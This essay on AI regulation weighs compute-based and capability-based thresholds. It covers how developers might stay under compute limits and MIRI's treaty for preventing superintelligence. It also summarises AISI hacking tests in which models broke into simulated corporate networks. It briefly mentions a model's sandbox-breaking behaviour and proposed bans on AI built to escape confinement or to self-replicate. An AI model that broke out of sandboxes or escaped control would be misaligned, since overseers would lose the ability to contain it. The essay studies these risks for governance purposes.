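Actual counts are lower than the forecasts. In November 2026, Epoch AI's public list contained 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. But the newest entries date from about mid-2025, and the list includes only models that developers have disclosed, so these figures are a minimum for 2026 and can't show whether the forecasts were too high.

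The list also shows how hard it is to verify compute without the developer's help. Many companies no longer publish the necessary details, so Epoch AI often has to estimate compute from benchmark scores, which measure capability. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Legislators use compute because it is supposedly easier to check than capability, but it is easy to verify only if the law gives the regulator access to records from the developer or its cloud provider.

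A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. It might cover, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Under this rule, the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. (The figures for fixed thresholds are running totals, so the fair comparison is with their yearly additions. At the median, the number of models above 10^25 would grow by 88 over 2027 and 2028.)

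The largest training runs now use about 10^27 FLOP, so the relative threshold would be 10^26, the same as in the state laws. If the largest runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, the relative threshold would rise to between 4 and 5 × 10^26 in a year, and the two would no longer match.

Hooker proposes a relative rule based on more than compute. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for specific dangers, and examine the top 5 to 10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty-risk threshold, which is set at 60% of median income and so moves as incomes change. Regulators would know roughly how many models they would have to examine and could hire enough staff to do it.

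But a relative threshold can stop covering a model that has become no safer. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that is covered today would drop out next year if a competitor trained one with enough additional compute to move the threshold. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since the threshold could move during a long training run. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. Relative thresholds are useful for finding the year's leading models, but poorly suited to tracking a danger that stays the same while more developers become able to create it.

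### A compute threshold for a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, and it wants to prohibit training above a compute threshold. Members of its technical governance team set out the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

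The limit is about a thousandth of the compute used in today's largest training runs. It is even below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), which were near the frontier when Scher and colleagues wrote. MIRI doesn't think these models are dangerous enough in themselves to justify a ban.

In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI says it would ideally limit capabilities directly. It uses compute instead because a model's capabilities can be tested only after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain.

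MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws can't settle this because they predict a model's errors on text, which someone would still have to translate into real abilities, and because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI concludes that the limit should be low, just as a driver heading towards a cliff in fog should brake when the distance is unknown.

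The post also allows for delay, since it expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10^24 run done 18 months from now would match a run of about 5 × 10^24 today.

This reverses Heim and Koessler's advice that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Their advice makes sense if regulators can correct a mistake, for example by testing a model after it passes the filter and then adding safeguards. MIRI thinks a single missed model could be fatal. If so, needlessly prohibiting even a very large number of models may be justified. People who consider superintelligence distant or controllable will see mainly the drawbacks of those prohibitions, and calculations about compute can't settle that disagreement.

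Enforcement pulls in the other direction, since larger runs are easier to detect. MIRI's plan would monitor clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, and the post says a cluster of that size would take 730 days to reach the ban. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip:

16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 723 days

So the figure is right if the chips run at top speed the whole time. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the run would take almost five years. But an H100 is about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, so a developer who trained that way at half the 8-bit top speed would again need about two years.

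A small hidden cluster therefore couldn't quickly break the ban on its own, but the same 16 chips would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week at top speed, or 18 days at 40% of that speed. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small. It set the lower threshold mainly so that hobbyists and other ordinary users wouldn't break the rules by accident.

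The scheme depends on dangerous training runs being large enough to find. One reader of the post thought it possible that 10^20 operations would be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could police training on that scale.

### Banning methods and combinations of traits

MIRI's proposed agreement would restrict some research as well as compute, because better algorithms would let developers do more within the compute limit. The research restrictions would cover work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would look for violations through interviews with researchers and tips from whistleblowers, among other means.

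For monitored training runs, MIRI suggests a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement. Developers could use these, and inspectors would flag anything newer. Inspectors would need only a record of what already existed, so the rule would also cover methods that haven't been invented yet, which nobody could ban by name.

They would still have to decide what counts as new. Developers constantly adjust learning rates, filter data differently and combine old techniques, and a harmless adjustment may look much like an important discovery. Inspectors would have to read and understand code, whereas under a compute limit they would only compare two numbers. The whitelist also doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. MIRI calls the arrangement a gamble that secret research won't make superintelligence possible at that scale.

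In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes targeting a combination of traits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant may be general and autonomous without being especially capable, and a powerful model that only answers questions is largely passive.

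These three traits are closer to the feared danger than any count of operations. But each is a matter of degree, and Aguirre acknowledges that "hard lines and definitions here are more difficult". People disagree about what AGI is and how they would recognise it. A legislator would have to specify how many tasks make a system general, and how long it must work without supervision to count as autonomous.

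Aguirre therefore proposes using the combination to determine liability instead of to ban systems. Developers and operators of systems with all three traits would be strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A company could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or low-compute, or safe and controllable enough.

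For the ban itself, he returns to numerical limits. He would start with 10^27 FLOP for the total compute behind any model output and 10^20 FLOP per second for how fast a system runs. The speed limit matches the capacity at which the Biden order required companies to report a computing cluster. The limit on total compute would already constrain the leading developers.

In a footnote, he also suggests forbidding some designs outright, including systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or are built to escape confinement. These categories need a boundary too, even though they sound more concrete than "autonomous" or "general". AI already helps write the code for its successors, so a ban on self-improvement would have to specify how much human involvement makes it acceptable. Compute avoids this problem once the law has settled what to count.

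## How can a capable model stay under a compute threshold?

A capable model can end up below a compute threshold either unintentionally or because its developer is evading the threshold, which makes it difficult to decide what to count. An outsider often can't tell which has happened, since a developer may have an ordinary reason for using a technique that also keeps compute out of the total.

### How fast the requirement falls

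Drift comes mostly from what researchers call algorithmic progress: better methods and better data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take this much in t years:

C = C₀ ÷ r^t

Until recently, the usual figure for r was about 3, which comes from a 2024 estimate of 2.83 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

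In newer estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls faster. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gave a best guess in February 2026 of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 takes one year. It takes more than three years at the low end of Ho's range and about seven months at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute, which is what a regulator with a threshold needs to know. Its median rate is 16-fold a year and its weighted average is about 60-fold.

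Writing any one of these numbers into a law would be unwise. Developers often keep their compute secret, so many of the trends are estimated from only a handful of models, and Ho mentions one that implied progress of 30,000-fold a year. Ho also acknowledges that his earlier paper assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and that dropping this assumption might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. But even if the compute needed for a given ability only halved each year, the slow end of Ho's range, an ability that takes 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 within five years.

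*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to an early form of the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, developers with small budgets benefit less than the headline rates suggest, and dangerous abilities will take longer to reach them. However, the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and it extrapolates to larger runs.

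Ho thinks that better data explains much of the remainder, and larger models wrote some of that data. This part of the progress isn't a pure saving, because somebody had to train the larger model and its compute is missing from the smaller model's total. (Some studies try to leave such models out and still find fast progress, so it can't be the whole explanation.)

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators will have to lower their thresholds and that dangerous training will eventually fit on clusters nobody monitors. At a tenfold reduction in required compute each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations to train would take only 10^22 four years later, which a 16-chip cluster could easily perform.

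### Capable models already below the thresholds

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For some models it also estimates training compute:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
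| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The two Chinese models at the bottom are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, yet they score at least 20 points higher than GPT-4, which is above it. For comparison, GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Kimi K2.5, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, roughly matched Grok 4 half a year after Grok 4's release, with perhaps a ninetieth of the compute. The exact ratio means little, because the Grok figure is speculative and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently.

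GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, would not have been a frontier model under California's law if the estimate of its training compute is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a newer example. It came third on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported in July 2026 that it has 104 billion active parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, pre-training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is almost five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so K3 is probably below the American state thresholds.

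V4-Pro itself is a delicate case. It has 49 billion active parameters, DeepSeek states, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*:

C ≈ 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 3% less compute than the European threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for different domains and distilled them into one. V4-Pro is above the threshold if these later stages took more than 3 × 10^23 operations and all of that compute counts, but it may not be if the specialists' training doesn't count.

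A company trying to evade the AI Act might well produce a model like this, but so might a company that was short of chips and never thought about the Act. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that American export controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to use less compute. A regulator who had to prove evasion would struggle to rule out a chip shortage as the explanation.

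### Learning from a larger model

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, estimates that distilling a larger "teacher" model into a small "student" can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times, though results vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Many of these models are tiny by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

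The teacher can also write ordinary text for the student to train on, which is one kind of synthetic data. Writing this text also takes compute, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and has it write a trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a teacher with a trillion active parameters would need:

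2 × (10^12) × (10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer then spends 5 × 10^24 operations training a student on this text. The student's official total depends on the counting rule:

| What the law counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| That, plus the teacher's writing | 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 2.07 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

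On the most natural reading, the American state laws give the lowest figure, because their counting rule mentions the original training run and later modifications but not the production of data. The EU's rules give the middle figure, because a recital of the AI Act includes "synthetic data generation" in the total, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines let the provider leave out the teacher's training. The highest figure is 41 times the lowest, a far larger difference than the 30% margin of error that the Commission tolerates.

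Pistillo and Villalobos describe a deliberate version of this, in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model that falls below. This would only partly avoid the state laws' requirements. The unreleased teacher is a frontier model, so its maker is still a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must still assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But the student, the model the public gets, would need no report of its own. A developer who instead pays another company for its model's outputs avoids the requirements more completely, because it has trained nothing above the threshold.

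It would be very hard to prove that a developer distilled a model to evade a compute threshold. Distillation is standard practice because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Almost any developer accused of evasion could say it was cutting the cost of serving its customers.

### Building on an existing model

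If a law counted each training run separately, a developer could pre-train a model to just below the threshold, then continue training it and call that fine-tuning. The EU and the three states prevent this by adding together the compute used in each stage. But the total still counts every operation equally, even though some contribute far more to a model's capability than others.

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest example. It was probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and it could also think for longer before answering. It scored 77% on a set of PhD-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, against 50%. Epoch AI and its collaborators estimate that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. A developer could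 therefore stop pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations, use 9 × 10^24 more for reasoning training, and finish at 9.9 × 10^25, just under the state laws' threshold, with a much better model than its total training compute would suggest.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They get this figure from a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Random variation between runs is about 1%, so they look for an improvement of at least 2%, to be reasonably sure it is real:

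0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An improvement that size takes 14.4% more compute, a figure that is then rounded up. The aim is to spare ordinary users, who had already published more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama by the end of 2024. This is sensible, but the calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model at the same rate as pre-training. The training that produced o1 would probably have used too little compute to count.

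Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further, so that the larger model starts with much of what the smaller one learned. Published figures for the compute saved range from 20% to 76%. At the upper end, a model that would take 10^26 operations to train from scratch takes 2.4 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10^25 operations or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^25.

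Special thresholds for particular techniques seem a poor idea, because the law would need a new number each time researchers published a new technique. When a developer enlarges a model and the law counts the compute used both before and after, the total is complete. The developer has found a method that needs less compute, as with any other algorithmic progress, and the remedy is to lower the threshold for everyone.

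### Spending the compute on answers instead

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it use more compute on each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites estimates that ten times more inference compute helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute, until the gains level off. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. For that to happen, each of the four tenfold increases in inference compute would have to be worth about 5.6 times more training compute.

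A model can make up for less training compute by using more compute at inference, but in most fields only up to a point. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually replaces about 100 times more training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. In these subjects, as in much computer hacking, it is easy to check whether an answer works, so a model can make many attempts and keep a good one.

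Cost offers some protection, because using a thousand times more compute per answer makes each answer roughly a thousand times more expensive, too much for most mass-market products. But someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few good answers. Ord observes that such misuse could become easier with more models, even though the cost makes stolen or openly released models less attractive for everyday work.

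Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal inference compute would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. But users often choose how much inference compute a model uses. The developer of an openly released model has no control over this, so the model's legal status could change months after release because of how someone else used it.

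Ord suggests a simpler rule with two thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for any system, and perhaps 10^24 for a system with further training that prepares it to use a lot of inference compute. This rule would at least depend on something the developer did. But leading developers now routinely train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would apply to almost every serious model, and legislators who want that could set a single threshold at 10^24.

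Existing law offers little help. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to stretch quite far to capture what makes reasoning models capable. The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this by requiring developers to account for inference compute when they assess the risks of a covered model, but that doesn't help with a model that never reaches the threshold. Here too, a good explanation is that developers adopted inference scaling because it works, not to evade the threshold.

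Developers can also use some of this compute to generate training examples. Ord describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that searched through thousands of possible moves to play better than its network could alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the improved play, then repeated the process. Eventually the network played at a professional level without any search. Ord says nobody has yet shown the same cycle working for language models. If it does work, a law that doesn't count the compute used to generate the examples will miss most of the compute that went into the model.

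### Splitting the work between sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres makes it harder to notice, but doesn't reduce the total compute and usually wastes some. The Biden order's reporting rule for large clusters applied to the machines in a single data centre, so a developer with ten sites, each slightly below the limit, would have had no cluster to report.

Hyperdimensional raises the same problem with proposals to make data centres check the identity of customers who buy a lot of compute. The rule needs a threshold, so anyone who wants to avoid the check knows how small to keep each purchase.

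Limited electricity supply gives large companies an ordinary reason to split their training runs. The head of the largest American utility said that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work", according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Companies can avoid this bottleneck by spreading a run across several smaller data centres near existing power plants.

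Training over the public internet, on machines belonging to many different people, would be much harder to regulate, but communication between the machines is an obstacle. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if home computers had to exchange updates after every step. Newer methods let each machine work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its updates, but lose some efficiency. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

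The largest such projects had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2025, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest ordinary training runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade.

Training over the internet is a minor problem for the American state laws but a serious one for a treaty that depends on inspecting data centres and sets a lower threshold. The largest active network that Epoch AI found was performing 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that speed, it would take 13 days to pass 10^24 FLOP, the point at which MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training. It would take about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP and three and a half years to reach 10^26.

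### Splitting the work between companies

Splitting training between legal entities doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, but it can divide the legal responsibility. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has exceeded the threshold itself. Under one reading of the California and New York laws, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer.

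*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. This covers subsidiaries, joint ventures and contracts, but not a company that publishes its half-finished model for anyone to download, because the paper would let developers exclude the compute behind free, open resources made by others. The paper partly addresses this by suggesting that developers should still have to count the compute behind anything they released themselves in the previous six months or so. But two companies with no agreement between them could still build on each other's open releases, and each would count only its own share. Companies routinely release and improve open models in this way for good reasons.

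### How much of the history should count?

Casper and colleagues' general rule is to count all the compute a developer spends on a project, including training the teacher model, preparing data, and training experimental versions that are later discarded. They criticise narrower guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which would count only the end-to-end training of the final model. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the reasoning model from which V3 had learned.

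One proposal would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers never have to choose between safety work and staying under the threshold. Because developers might label other work as safety work, they would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. The proposal would also set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and exceeding either would be enough for a model to be covered. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while text written by machines is cheap but takes compute, so a developer who avoids one threshold tends to exceed the other.

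Adding the teacher's full compute to each student's would cover the student in the earlier example, at 2.07 × 10^26. It would also cover a tiny model that learned to sort customer emails from the same teacher. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students wouldn't solve this, because with ten students, the one in the example would count as 2.7 × 10^25, and the developer could lower that further by training more students.

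The $5 million clause that New York dropped from the RAISE Act was a neater solution, because the email sorter would have cost far too little to be covered. But $5 million was probably too high. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $7 million for 10^25 operations, training the student in the example would have cost $3.5 million, or $4.9 million with the cost of generating the teacher's text included, so the clause would narrowly have missed it. A lower threshold, or one set in FLOP, would have made the clause more useful.

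Pistillo and Villalobos offer two other remedies for distillation. The law could cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which would include the student in the example but also the email sorter. Or the threshold for distilled models could be ten times lower, to offset the compute that distillation saves. That would lower it to 10^24 operations in the EU, which would cover the student in the example, and to 10^25 in the American states, which would not.

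### The accidental frontier developer

Any rule that adds up all the compute used to train a model also affects companies that did little of the training. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Curl (2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and California counted the original training, Airbnb might count as a frontier developer. It might not know this, because Alibaba didn't disclose how much compute it had used.

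The risk is small now. Epoch AI estimates that one of the larger open Qwen models of 2025 took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a twentieth of California's threshold. But the risk will increase as open models get larger. A small start-up could have the same problem as Airbnb, because California's basic reporting duty doesn't depend on revenue.

The opposite rule, which counts only each company's own compute, would exempt Airbnb. It would also exempt companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, and Harvey, which makes legal tools. Curl worries that companies like these could fine-tune open models to offer near-frontier abilities with little oversight. Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources has the same weakness.

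Curl would count all the compute but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. The law would cover Google but not Airbnb. But the legislature would have to define "substantial", and a company that builds one dangerous model as a side project might not meet the definition.

The Commission's guidelines instead use the size of the modification. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. Fine-tuning the Qwen model above, which has 22 billion active parameters, on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is so far below the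 limit that Airbnb could be confident it hadn't taken on a provider's duties, even without knowing how much compute Alibaba used.

Of the proposed rules, this one deals best with accidental cases, but it is too lenient on deliberate ones. When DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the original training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. A company that did the same to another developer's model would stay well below the one-third limit. A limit of 15% would catch that company but still miss one that repeated what OpenAI did with o1. The compute used in a modification is a poor guide to how much ability it adds, so somebody has to test the modified model to find out.

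## How can a definition rest on measured performance?

A little extra training can make a model much more capable, and counting the operations used in training doesn't show by how much. A definition based on performance depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by distilling the model, splitting the work between companies or finding a more efficient algorithm.

The hard part is specifying the tests. Suppose a law covered any model that can break into a well-defended company network. Someone would have to choose the network, decide what counts as breaking in, and set the score at which the law applies. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is unreliable, but it may still be useful to a criminal who can try ten times.

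The law would also have to specify the elicitation effort, meaning how hard testers try to draw out a model's best performance. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and plotted the steps completed against the tokens used. A legislator who wants a single score has to choose a token limit, and a low limit will make every model look safer.

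The choice of tester also matters. Developers know best how to get good results from their own models, but they would also bear the extra duties. Outside testers may have little time. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. One test before release may not be enough, because users keep finding better prompts and tools.

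### The model or the product?

A definition based on measured performance has to specify whether it covers the model or the product, because the two could get very different scores. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

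Fable's filters block requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), along with most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A regulator who tested Fable on hacking tasks would therefore be grading Opus 4.8 on many of them.

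A product's score can also change when the company adjusts the filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If a law relied on product tests, a product would need a new test after every such adjustment.

Testing the underlying model with its safeguards off makes more sense, because users sometimes get round safeguards and a thief who stole the model's parameters could run it without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's own staff may also use a less restricted version. The safeguards should still count in deciding what the law requires of the developer. For example, a developer might have to show that its safeguards work before offering a covered model to the public.

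### What one hacking test found

AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier tests, it had no planted way in.

The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details. The testers gave it the goal of recovering the scrambled form of the research administrator's password and no further guidance, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

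AISI published the results on December 1, 2026:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

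The result depended heavily on how many tokens the model was allowed to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, its fastest run cost about $50, which suggests roughly 22 million tokens at the same average price. AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens for some earlier estimates of hacking ability. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed every time, and a law relying on the test would have treated it like GPT-5.6 Sol.

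Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets. The software lacked the latest patches, and no security staff were watching. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. If this had been a legal test, a developer could reasonably have challenged the result because of that mistake.

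Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the scores as a minimum because better tools, a bigger budget or human help could improve them.

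*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security testing company Irregular, shows a smaller gap between the models on another set of tests. On the hard tasks in a benchmark that uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 17%. Neither solved any of the tasks in the top tier. A definition based on Zero Energy would have covered GPT-6 Astra and exempted GPT-5.6 Sol, while one that required a 50% success rate on Irregular's hard tasks would have exempted both.

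### How far can a law rely on a score?

A test uses a sample of tasks, so some of the score is luck. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that solves 80% of 50 tasks:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. If the capability threshold is 80%, a model with a true rate of 75% has about a one in four chance of reaching it by luck, and one with a true rate of 85% has about a one in eight chance of missing it.

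Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 700. Running that many is feasible for short questions but not for networks that each take five months to build. AISI can repeat attempts on the same network, but it learns little from them about how the model would do on a different one. Even for the same network, a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

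AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where the estimates are uncertain and stops once they are precise enough. A regulator could do the same, but a model very close to the threshold might need an enormous number of tasks, so the law should specify whether to cover a model when the result is uncertain. With 50 tasks and a threshold of 80%, a rule that covers every model whose true success rate might be 80% would cover one that scored 70%. A rule that requires confidence that the true rate is at least 80% would cover only models that scored about 90% or more. For a filter that leads to further tests, the first rule seems better, because covering a model by mistake burdens the developer relatively little.

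Tests also become outdated quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic. A law with a 50% threshold would have covered no models in early 2025 but would now cover Fable. This isn't a flaw in the law if 50% marks a real danger, but once most new models pass, the test no longer distinguishes the few that need closer attention.

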